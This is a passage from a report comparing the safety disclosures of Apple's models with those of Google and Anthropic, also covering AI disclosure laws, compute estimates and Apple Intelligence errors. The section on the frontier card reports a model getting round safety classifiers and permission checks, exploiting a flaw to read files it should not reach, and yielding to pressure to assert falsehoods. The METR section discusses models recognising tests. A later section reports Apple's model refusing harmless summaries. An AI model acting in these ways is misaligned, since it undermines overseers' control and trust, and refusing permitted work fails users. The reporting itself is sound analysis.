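| **Training data** | Five kinds of source; no cut-off date | Kinds of data, filtering, cut-off of January 2025 | Kinds of source, web crawler, cut-off of June 2026 |

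### What Google reports about a small model

Gemma 4 is the fairer comparison for the models on Apple's phones. Its smallest version has 2.3 billion effective parameters, not counting some large lookup tables, while AFM 3 Core has 3 billion. Another version has about 25 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion at a time, which is close to AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion and uses 1 to 4 billion.

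Google discloses only a little more about safety than Apple does. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for every model size and "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models, but gives no figures for either. Apple's claim of "significant progress" is only slightly vaguer. In 2024, Apple published violation rates for its own models and ten others, which is more safety data than Google published for Gemma 4 two years later.

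Google clarifies two points that Apple left open even in 2024. It ran its tests without safety filters, so readers know the results describe the models alone. It also says it kept "unjustified refusals low", though readers can't verify this claim either.

Apple reports no results on weapons or hacking for its phone model, and Google reports none for Gemma 4. Google says that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models and that it followed its Frontier Safety Framework, so it may well have run such tests. The omission is more serious for Gemma in one respect, because Google lets anyone download and modify the weights and cannot recall a copy that someone has stripped of its safety training. But outsiders can also run whatever tests they like on those weights. Apple's licence and guardrails make that much harder with its phone model, so the public depends more on Apple's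 own disclosures.

Google's documents are much more informative about what the models can do. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest Gemma 4 model scores 43.4 percent and the largest 84.3 percent. The version closest in design to AFM 3 Core Advanced scores 82.3 percent.

These scores weaken the argument that a small model must be weak. The smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model with about a tenth of the parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced may know far less science than its Gemma counterpart, since Apple uses it for things like voices and dictation. Gemma also earned its scores in a mode where it reasons before answering, and exam questions don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a high score would be a reason to check for that ability, and Apple's overview gives graders'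 preferences instead of scores on standard tests.

The list of limitations is the weakest part of Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4. The card warns that the model may state outdated facts, miss sarcasm or lack common sense, which is true of nearly any language model. Apple's advice to developers not to use its phone model for mathematics or code is more helpful.

Google's timetable also makes Apple's missing technical report look less unusual. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, and published the technical report in July. By early December, Apple's newest models had been on sale for less than three months. Unlike Google, however, Apple had promised its report for the summer.

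### What a frontier card adds

Anthropic's card differs from the other two most clearly in how much bad news it contains:

- Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.
- It was less honest under pressure. When an operator's instructions asked it to assert something false and the harm seemed low, it went along more often.
- While working inside Anthropic, it occasionally got round safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored.
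- An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Anthropic also discloses its judgment that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it held that view "with some uncertainty". It therefore released the public version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Readers can follow the reasoning from a test to a release decision, which they cannot do with any of Apple's documents.

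Anthropic also reports some results as inconclusive. For example, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic said the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

Much of this would be out of place in a report on a model that summarises notifications, but the material on prompt injection is more relevant to Apple. Anthropic tests separately whether hidden instructions can hijack its model while it writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. Apple could run similar tests for each type of action that Siri AI takes, and publish how often attacks succeed.

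Anthropic's tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating would also suit Apple, because people are much more likely to raise these subjects with a voice assistant than to ask it about pathogens. Apple has not published separate results for any of these subjects.

The September card's candor was normal for Anthropic. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also reported that Opus 5.5, when working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Apple has never reported that a new model did worse than an old one on safety.

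Outside testing adds less independence than the card's length might suggest. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose whom to invite and wrote the summary. Even so, an outside tester found the incident with the files, and Anthropic reported it publicly.

### Where Apple discloses more

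Apple has been considerably more open than Anthropic about how its models work. Li and colleagues describe the design of both 2025 models. In the phone model, some layers reuse the working memory of others, and Apple trained the model to work with its parameters compressed to 2 bits each. The server model has parallel tracks that can run largely independently, and it uses only some of its parameters at each step.

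Apple continued to disclose some details of its models' design and training in 2026. It described the design of AFM 3 Core Advanced and said it had specialised all five models from a common foundation. It trained them on public, licensed or purchased, open-source and synthetic data, and on data from dedicated studies, but didn't give the proportions.

Anthropic describes the training data for Fable and Mythos 5.1 in one paragraph and does not disclose the models' size or architecture. It disclosed just as little about the previous versions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists those versions' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

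The architecture details Apple publishes have some value for safety because they can help experts ask better questions, such as whether compression weakened the phone model's safety training. Parents can't use them to judge whether Siri AI is safe for a child. The details would be more valuable if Apple also reported whether compression had weakened that training.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

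A wider survey confirms that leading developers often withhold what Apple disclosed in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering the data, labour and computing power behind a company's flagship model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but for six of the 13, including Anthropic, they gathered the information themselves, using an AI agent to help them search.

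| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The overall average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers replaced or tightened many indicators. Companies also cooperated less, with 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before.

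Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size, architecture and the kinds of input it accepts. Yet Google has described Gemma 4 in detail, which suggests that a company may be open about its small models and secretive about its best ones. Apple shows a milder version of the same pattern. It would probably have earned some points in this category for its 2025 phone model, but it might get none for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, whose size it has not disclosed.

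Apple is not among the 13 companies the index scores. Wan and colleagues contacted 23, so Apple's absence alone doesn't show whether it declined or was never asked. Either way, the index can't be used to rank Apple against the frontier labs.

The results suggest why Apple might face little pressure to disclose more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models. Corporate buyers probably ask for such documents before they sign a contract, and people buying a phone generally don't. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Stanford CRFM classes only two of the companies as purely consumer businesses, and Amazon, one of the four business suppliers, finished in the middle group.

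The score also measures how well a company documents a model, not how safely the model behaves, so IBM could earn 95 points with a model that behaved badly. Complete documents aren't always helpful, either. AIAL scored Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training data at 88.89 for transparency but only 65.79 for usefulness.

### What a long report cannot settle

Frontier labs' reports contain many numbers, but readers often can't tell which ones would have changed the company's decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews system cards, makes this complaint about the card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise from the card, teams worked on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report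 scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, the one for developing new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reversed it. He calls such judgments "a function of vibes", but concedes that they usually turn out well. The objection is serious because if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a company can keep finding that the latest one hasn't quite reached the threshold.

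METR raised a deeper problem in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That part, more than 60 pages long, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims and lists its limitations. One is that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

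METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A long report does not guarantee safety, but it is still more useful than a short one because it gives reviewers more to examine. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down and shown METR some of the evidence behind it. Apple has published no argument about its 2026 models that a reviewer could examine in the same way.

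METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models still had limited capabilities, and much less because of their safeguards or training. People who think Apple's models are safe enough usually give the same reason, but without capability tests from Apple to support it.

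## Which disclosure laws reach Apple

Some laws now require AI developers to publish the kind of risk assessment that Apple has never released. The strictest apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. Apple's 2025 models were far below that level, but Apple hasn't published enough about AFM 3 Cloud Pro for outsiders to tell whether that model is also below it. Other laws apply when a company releases an AI system to the public or has enough users. These cover Apple, but they deal mostly with training data and content labels, not with how a model behaves.

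### Laws based on training compute

California was the first state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Apple's revenue averages more than that per day, so the only uncertainty is whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

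A large frontier developer must publish a frontier safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report, either separately or as part of a system card. The report gives basic facts, such as supported languages and intended uses, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Apple's June 2026 overview already contains some of the basic facts, but the risk results would be new.

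The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Even if the law applied to Apple, it wouldn't require the company to assess biased pictures or misleading summaries.

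Frontier developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see those reports. The law also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, so Apple could report voluntarily. Apple would worry more about the publicity than about the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*.

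New York and Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

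Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. It also requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. If the law applied to Apple, outsiders would for the first time have an independent check on whether the company kept the commitments in its safety documents.

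The European Union's AI Act starts to apply at much lower levels of compute. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or pictures or video from text.

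| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Framework, risk summary with each new model, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much the same, plus a filed disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
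| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10^23, as a rule of thumb | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 | Risk tests and safeguards, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025 |

The California Legislature deliberately chose a high threshold. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that models behind the frontier may need further legislation. Apple is a large company, but revenue matters only once a company has passed the compute test, so Apple's revenue alone doesn't bring it under the law.

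### How much compute Apple's 2025 models took

A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model processes during training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For a sparse model, this calculation includes only the parameters used for that token.

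Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of tokens, a model would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters, more than 500 times as many.

Li and colleagues report that Apple first trained its 2025 phone model on about 14 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Apple then built a larger "teacher" from that model using another trillion tokens, and retrained the phone model on the final 1.4 trillion tokens to imitate the teacher. It isn't clear how many active parameters the teacher had. If it had twice as many as the phone model, these steps bring the total to a little over 3 × 10^23 operations.

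Apple trained the 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens. In its overview that June, it described the model as comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Scout in total and active parameters. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters, so training Apple's model would have taken about 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

| Threshold | 2025 phone model | 2025 server model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | About 3 times the threshold | About 14 times the threshold |
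| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | About one thirtieth | About one seventh |
| 10^26 (US states) | About one three-hundredth | About one seventieth |

The estimates leave out some later training, including what taught the models to understand images. The omitted training would change an answer in the table only if it multiplied the server model's total by seven.

The hardware provides a separate check on the server model. Li and colleagues report that Apple used 8,192 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each of which can in theory perform about 459 trillion operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, the chips would need ten months to reach the US threshold of 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, they would need over two years. Apple released its second generation of models about a year after its first, so the 2025 server model was almost certainly below the threshold.

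At the same realistic rate, the chips could have reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in about 11 weeks, so the hardware alone can't rule out that the server model reached it. The conclusion that the model was below the threshold depends on Apple's comparison with Llama 4 Scout.

On these figures, both 2025 models exceed the EU's lower threshold, so Apple very probably has duties under Article 53 for either model it offers in Europe. Apple lists the AI Act in its index of legal notices, so it evidently accepts that some of the Act applies to it. But much of the required documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and the public may never see it.

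Companies can voluntarily sign the Commission's code of practice to show that they comply. The 21 listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Apple isn't on the list. The law doesn't require it to sign, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, and outsiders can't hold it to the code.

Apple's reasons for staying out are unclear. CCIA Europe, a trade group that represents Apple, criticised the code's demands as disproportionate when the code was published, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. But the group also represents Google and Amazon, which both signed the code.

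### What outsiders can't calculate for 2026

Apple has not published token counts for its 2026 models or the sizes of AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so both numbers in the formula are missing for those two models.

The phone models are easier to judge because their sizes are public, and it is extremely implausible that training either one took 10^26 operations. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and would have needed about 5,600 trillion training tokens to reach that total, about 400 times as many as its predecessor was trained on. AFM 3 Core Advanced uses at most 4 billion parameters at a time and would have needed about 4,200 trillion tokens.

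However, Apple says that all its 2026 models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them. The state laws count the compute used in the original training run as well as in later modifications. If the foundation was a large model that Apple cut down to fit a phone, the compute used to train it would arguably count towards the phone models' totals too. Apple doesn't explain what the foundation was.

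Apple also says it "significantly scaled" the first stage of training. AFM 3 Cloud would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold if its training used about seven times as much compute as the 2025 server model, which is plausible after a year of heavy investment. It would need about seventy times as much to reach the US threshold, which is much less likely.

AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the hardest to classify. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. Training a model that good from scratch usually takes a lot of compute, though a developer can use less by having the model learn from an existing one.

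Press reports collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describe a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters that Google modified to run on Apple's servers, with a more capable successor to follow. Neither report establishes what AFM 3 Cloud Pro is, but the numbers show how far an estimate can move:

- If all 1.2 trillion parameters were active and Google trained the model on 13.4 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the US threshold.
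- If a tenth were active and the model saw 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of that threshold.

Both results exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The token counts and the share of active parameters are guesses, and somewhat higher values would put the first result above 10^26. Apple or Google could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the amount of compute used in training.

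Apple's lawyers presumably decided that SB 53 didn't apply to the company. The law was already in force when AFM 3 Cloud Pro reached the public in September 2026. If Apple were a large frontier developer, it would have had to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessments by then, and it has published neither. The lawyers may have decided that the model was below the threshold, or that Google was the developer.

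### Who is responsible for a model built with Google

Apple and Google's descriptions of their collaboration are hard to fit into legal categories. The phrase "based on" Gemini in their joint statement could mean any of several arrangements, and in its June overview, Apple presents the training as its own work.

Subramanya was more specific about four of the five models, all except AFM 3 Cloud Pro. MacRumors quotes him as saying that Apple trained them on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", which is a form of distillation. The article describes what AFM 3 Cloud Pro does and where it runs, but not how the companies made it. The model with the least certain legal position therefore has the least public information about its origins.

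Simon found one trace of Google's technology in AFM 3 Core Advanced. Its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Google's Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to train one model to imitate another, so the match fits Subramanya's account, but it doesn't show that Apple started from a Google model's parameters.

The laws would treat AFM 3 Cloud Pro differently depending on how it came about:

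| Possible origin | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Apple trained its own model and used Gemini's answers as training material | Apple is the developer; Gemini's own training compute probably doesn't count | Apple is the provider |
| Apple fine-tuned a Gemini model | Gemini's original training compute counts; whether Apple becomes a frontier developer is unclear | Apple becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes took more than about a third of the original compute |
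| Google trained a model to Apple's order | Google is the developer, unless Apple "initiated the training" | Probably Apple, because it offers the model under its own name |

All three state laws count the compute from a model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a Gemini model above 10^26 operations would still be a frontier model after Apple adapted it. But California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Under a strict reading, Apple would have to use that much compute itself, though a looser reading could count Google's compute toward Apple's total.

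The strict reading is more natural, because under the loose one any company that briefly fine-tuned a very large open model would count as a frontier developer. New York uses the same wording as California. The engrossed Illinois text is slightly more open to the loose reading, since it requires only that a person trained a frontier model using enough compute.

None of the three state laws mentions distillation. A distilled model has its own training run, and the laws appear to count only the compute used for that run and for later changes to the same model. A company could therefore distill its model from one far above the compute threshold and still stay below the threshold itself. This is a weakness in using compute to measure danger, because distillation produces more capability with less compute.

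New York's RAISE Act originally had a two-part definition of a frontier model, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* notes. The second part covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's. Apple's four distilled models, or at least the larger ones, might well have met the original definition, but they probably don't meet the current one.

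The state laws also cover a person who "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The phrase probably refers to a developer whose training run hasn't finished, but a regulator could argue that commissioning a model counts as initiating its training. The AI Act is clearer. It treats a company as the provider if it commissions a model and offers it under its own name, and Apple calls these models Apple Foundation Models.

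Google may have duties of its own. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use or modification, and Apple would be a third party. If Google gave Apple a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, Google might have had to publish a report on that model, even if nobody else could use it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which could cover much of a joint project. Neither the joint statement nor Apple's overview mentions a Google safety document that covers Apple's models.

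None of the three state laws places its main duties on a company that only puts another developer's frontier model into its products. If Google is the developer of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, these laws would not require Apple to publish a risk assessment, even if Apple offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. Any report from Google would presumably describe Google's tests of the model, not how Siri AI behaves with access to someone's messages and apps.

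### Laws based on public release and number of users

A separate California disclosure law applies to Apple even if it keeps its models small or works with Google. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data. According to the California Legislature's summary, it covers systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, and it has no minimum for compute. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and developers must also post documentation before releasing a new system or substantially modifying an old one.

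Apple published its training-data summary on the day of the deadline. The summary doesn't name the law, but it addresses the subjects the law lists one by one. Apple has collected text for training since 2018 and images since 2020. It says its data includes "trillions of individual data points" and some material protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights. It names its own web crawler, Applebot, but no licensed publisher or purchased dataset.

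The summary covers all of Apple's generative systems together, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. It also predates Apple's third generation of models by more than eight months. Those models added abilities such as generating photorealistic pictures, and at least some of the changes look substantial enough to require new documentation. If Apple hasn't revised the summary since January, it would have to argue that the general wording already covers the new models.

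That argument is plausible for most of the data, because the June overview lists much the same kinds of sources. It is weaker for the Gemini outputs that Subramanya described. According to the summary, Apple uses "generated text, images, audio, and other content", which could include output from another company's model, but readers couldn't tell from this that Google's models helped to train Apple's.

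A second California law, the AI Transparency Act, covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Apple's user numbers have no effect under SB 53, but they matter here, and Image Playground alone very probably exceeds a million. As amended in October 2025, the law applies from 2 August 2026. It requires covered companies to embed hidden marks in pictures, video and sound that their systems make or alter, to let users add a visible label, and to offer a free detection tool.

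Apple's new SynthID watermark should help it meet the requirement for hidden marks, but Apple didn't announce a detection tool with it. The law requires a tool that can tell people whether a company's *own* system made or altered the content, which a general SynthID detector might not do. Apple could solve this by recording its name in the mark or the metadata and giving the public a way to read it.

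The amended law will also apply to Apple as a maker of cameras. It requires new phones and other recording devices produced for sale in California from 2028 to let users embed information about a picture's origin. Apple could then be legally required to offer its Reference Image feature or something close to it.

Europe has a similar labeling rule, which requires providers to mark AI-generated or altered content in a machine-readable form (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies based on what a system produces, regardless of how much compute went into it.

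In June, the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply with this rule, separate from the code for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Google was one of them, and its announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), lists Apple among the companies it was working with to promote trust in content across platforms. This confirms that the two companies cooperate on labels, but not that Apple signed the code.

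## What to expect from a developer with small models and a huge user base

In December 2024, in the week Apple Intelligence launched in Britain, some iPhones displayed a lock-screen alert under the BBC's name that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple's notification summary feature had generated the claim. The model behind it was far too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but it still attributed a false claim about a real person to a broadcaster.

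### The notification summaries

The feature groups several alerts from one app and rewrites them as a single short one. The BBC reported that the other two items in the Mangione alert, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader had no particular reason to doubt the first. A similar error had appeared on 21 November, when a summary of New York Times alerts apparently read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister.

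The BBC complained in December, but Apple didn't respond until 6 January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. By then Apple's summaries of BBC alerts had also included false claims that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple replied that the feature was optional and still in beta, and that an update would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. It also asked users to report bad summaries.

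Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". The objection is strong for this product because people use summaries to avoid opening every alert, and following a label's instruction to check the original takes away much of that benefit.

Later in January, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps after another error in a summary of Washington Post alerts, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes. Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics. In an on-screen notice, Apple warned that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning" of a notification, as quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*.

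News summaries returned in July 2025 in test versions of iOS 26. Users could now switch summaries on or off for each category of app. Anyone who chose the news category saw a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", and each summary carried a caption naming Apple Intelligence as its author. Apple said it had improved the summaries, according to a MacRumors report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple reintroduces Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for News apps* (2025). Ars Technica's *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer* reports that Apple wouldn't give details of the changes when asked.

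Apple deserves some credit for suspending a heavily advertised feature about a month after the BBC's complaint. But it has never published how often the summaries were false, what caused the errors or what test result persuaded it to bring them back. It also had some warning. In its 2024 tests, its own graders had rated 10 percent of notification summaries as poor, whether clumsy or false.

Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no developer could meet. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies have no systematic way to guarantee that a model won't make things up, short of having people check its output.

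A published error rate is a more realistic demand, and outsiders have already measured one for similar products. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) analyses 41,331 news article summaries written by the AI features in three web browsers. In an average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. These figures can't substitute for Apple's, because a full article gives a model much more information than a few headlines do.

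### What independent studies found

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) is the largest outside study of bias in Apple Intelligence. The non-profit published it in February, four months before Apple announced its current models. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives details of the tests and reports that the non-profit reached Apple's phone model through the framework for app developers.

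| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories in four versions, each summarised ten times | Summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian people |
| Names | 200 real BBC headlines | Summaries kept 80% of women's first names and 69% of men's |
| Jobs and gender | More than 70,000 texts with two workers and an ambiguous pronoun | The model assigned the pronoun to one worker in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices fitted a gender stereotype |
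| Other social groups | 900 ambiguous texts | The model invented a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of those fitted a stereotype |

In one text, one of two clients had tested positive for something, but the text didn't specify which client. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

A model that assigned pronouns at random would fit the stereotype about half the time, so 67 percent is evidence of bias, though not overwhelming bias. The more basic fault is that the model usually made a choice the text didn't support.

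AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* stresses that the researchers tailored their texts to be ambiguous. This is a good reason not to treat the 15 percent as the share of everyday summaries that invent something about a person. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse the errors of Apple's model, because when AI Forensics gave the same scenarios to Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, it invented links in only 6 percent of them.

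*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the phone model that Apple offers developers on 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model gave a confident, invented answer to 69 percent of them. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, did so for 26, 13 and 7 percent.

Apple has a partial defence, because it tells developers not to use the model as a source of general knowledge. But summarising is one of the model's main uses, and the results there were mixed. An AI grader judged 86 percent of its summaries faithful to the source, the highest score of the four models. Apple's model also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news stories, while the other three refused none. Apple offers developers a more permissive guardrail setting for this, but it made almost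 no difference. Apple has given no figure for such refusals, so this is the best available measure.

Pandey and colleagues also checked whether users could spot the errors. They compared 3,019 confident answers, right and wrong, on 15 features that a user can see, including length, hedging and readability. A program trained on those features could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

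Any developer can reduce confidently made-up answers by having an app ask the model the same question five times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. On 76 questions with false premises, this cut such answers from 75 percent to under 3 percent. The remedy is only partial because it requires five times the computing, and the app would answer only 28 percent of ordinary factual questions.

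The evidence on Apple's server model is more favourable. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* tested the model by giving it identical résumés under names typical of different ethnic groups and asking it to pick a candidate. The model answered that it couldn't choose between equal qualifications. When forced to choose, it always picked the first résumé in the list, whatever the name. Selecting by list order is arbitrary but not racially biased, although the paper cautions that subtler bias could remain.

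None of these results clearly applies to Apple's third generation. The bias studies came out before Apple announced it, and Pandey and colleagues didn't record which operating system version they used.

### Rare errors at Apple's scale

To illustrate the effect of scale with invented numbers, suppose Apple's features produce a billion outputs a day and one in 10,000 contains a serious error. Users would then receive 100,000 serious errors a day. A billion outputs is plausible because it is about five a day for each of 200 million users, roughly the number implied by Tim Cook's claim about active users.

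An error that occurs in about one of every 10,000 outputs is easy to miss before release. A tester who checked 1,000 typical outputs would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. For a 95 percent chance, the tester would have to check about 30,000.

Capability thresholds miss this kind of harm. They concern what a model can do at its best, but the BBC alerts went wrong because the model did a simple job badly. A more capable model would probably have made fewer such mistakes. False summaries also harm many people slightly instead of causing a single disaster, and most of these errors would never make the news.

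Apple's scale also means that many people receive the same mistakes. A careless human assistant misreads only one person's messages, and other assistants have different faults. But if a model tends to link gay people with positive test results, it has the same tendency on every phone it runs on.

### What privacy keeps Apple from seeing

Apple can't easily count these errors. The phone model's output stays on the phone unless the user shares it, and Private Cloud Compute doesn't store requests, so Apple can't review them later. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* contrasts this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose developers store conversations and use them to improve their models.

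This benefits users, especially in features that read private messages. But it means Apple can't check a random sample of last week's summaries. When the BBC complained, Apple probably couldn't look up how many people had seen the false headline.

Outsiders face other obstacles. When the researchers tested Private Cloud Compute, Apple gave other companies' software no access to it and limited how many requests each device could make. They also found that the device selects the phone model or the server without notifying the user, so someone who reports a bad answer may not know which model produced it.

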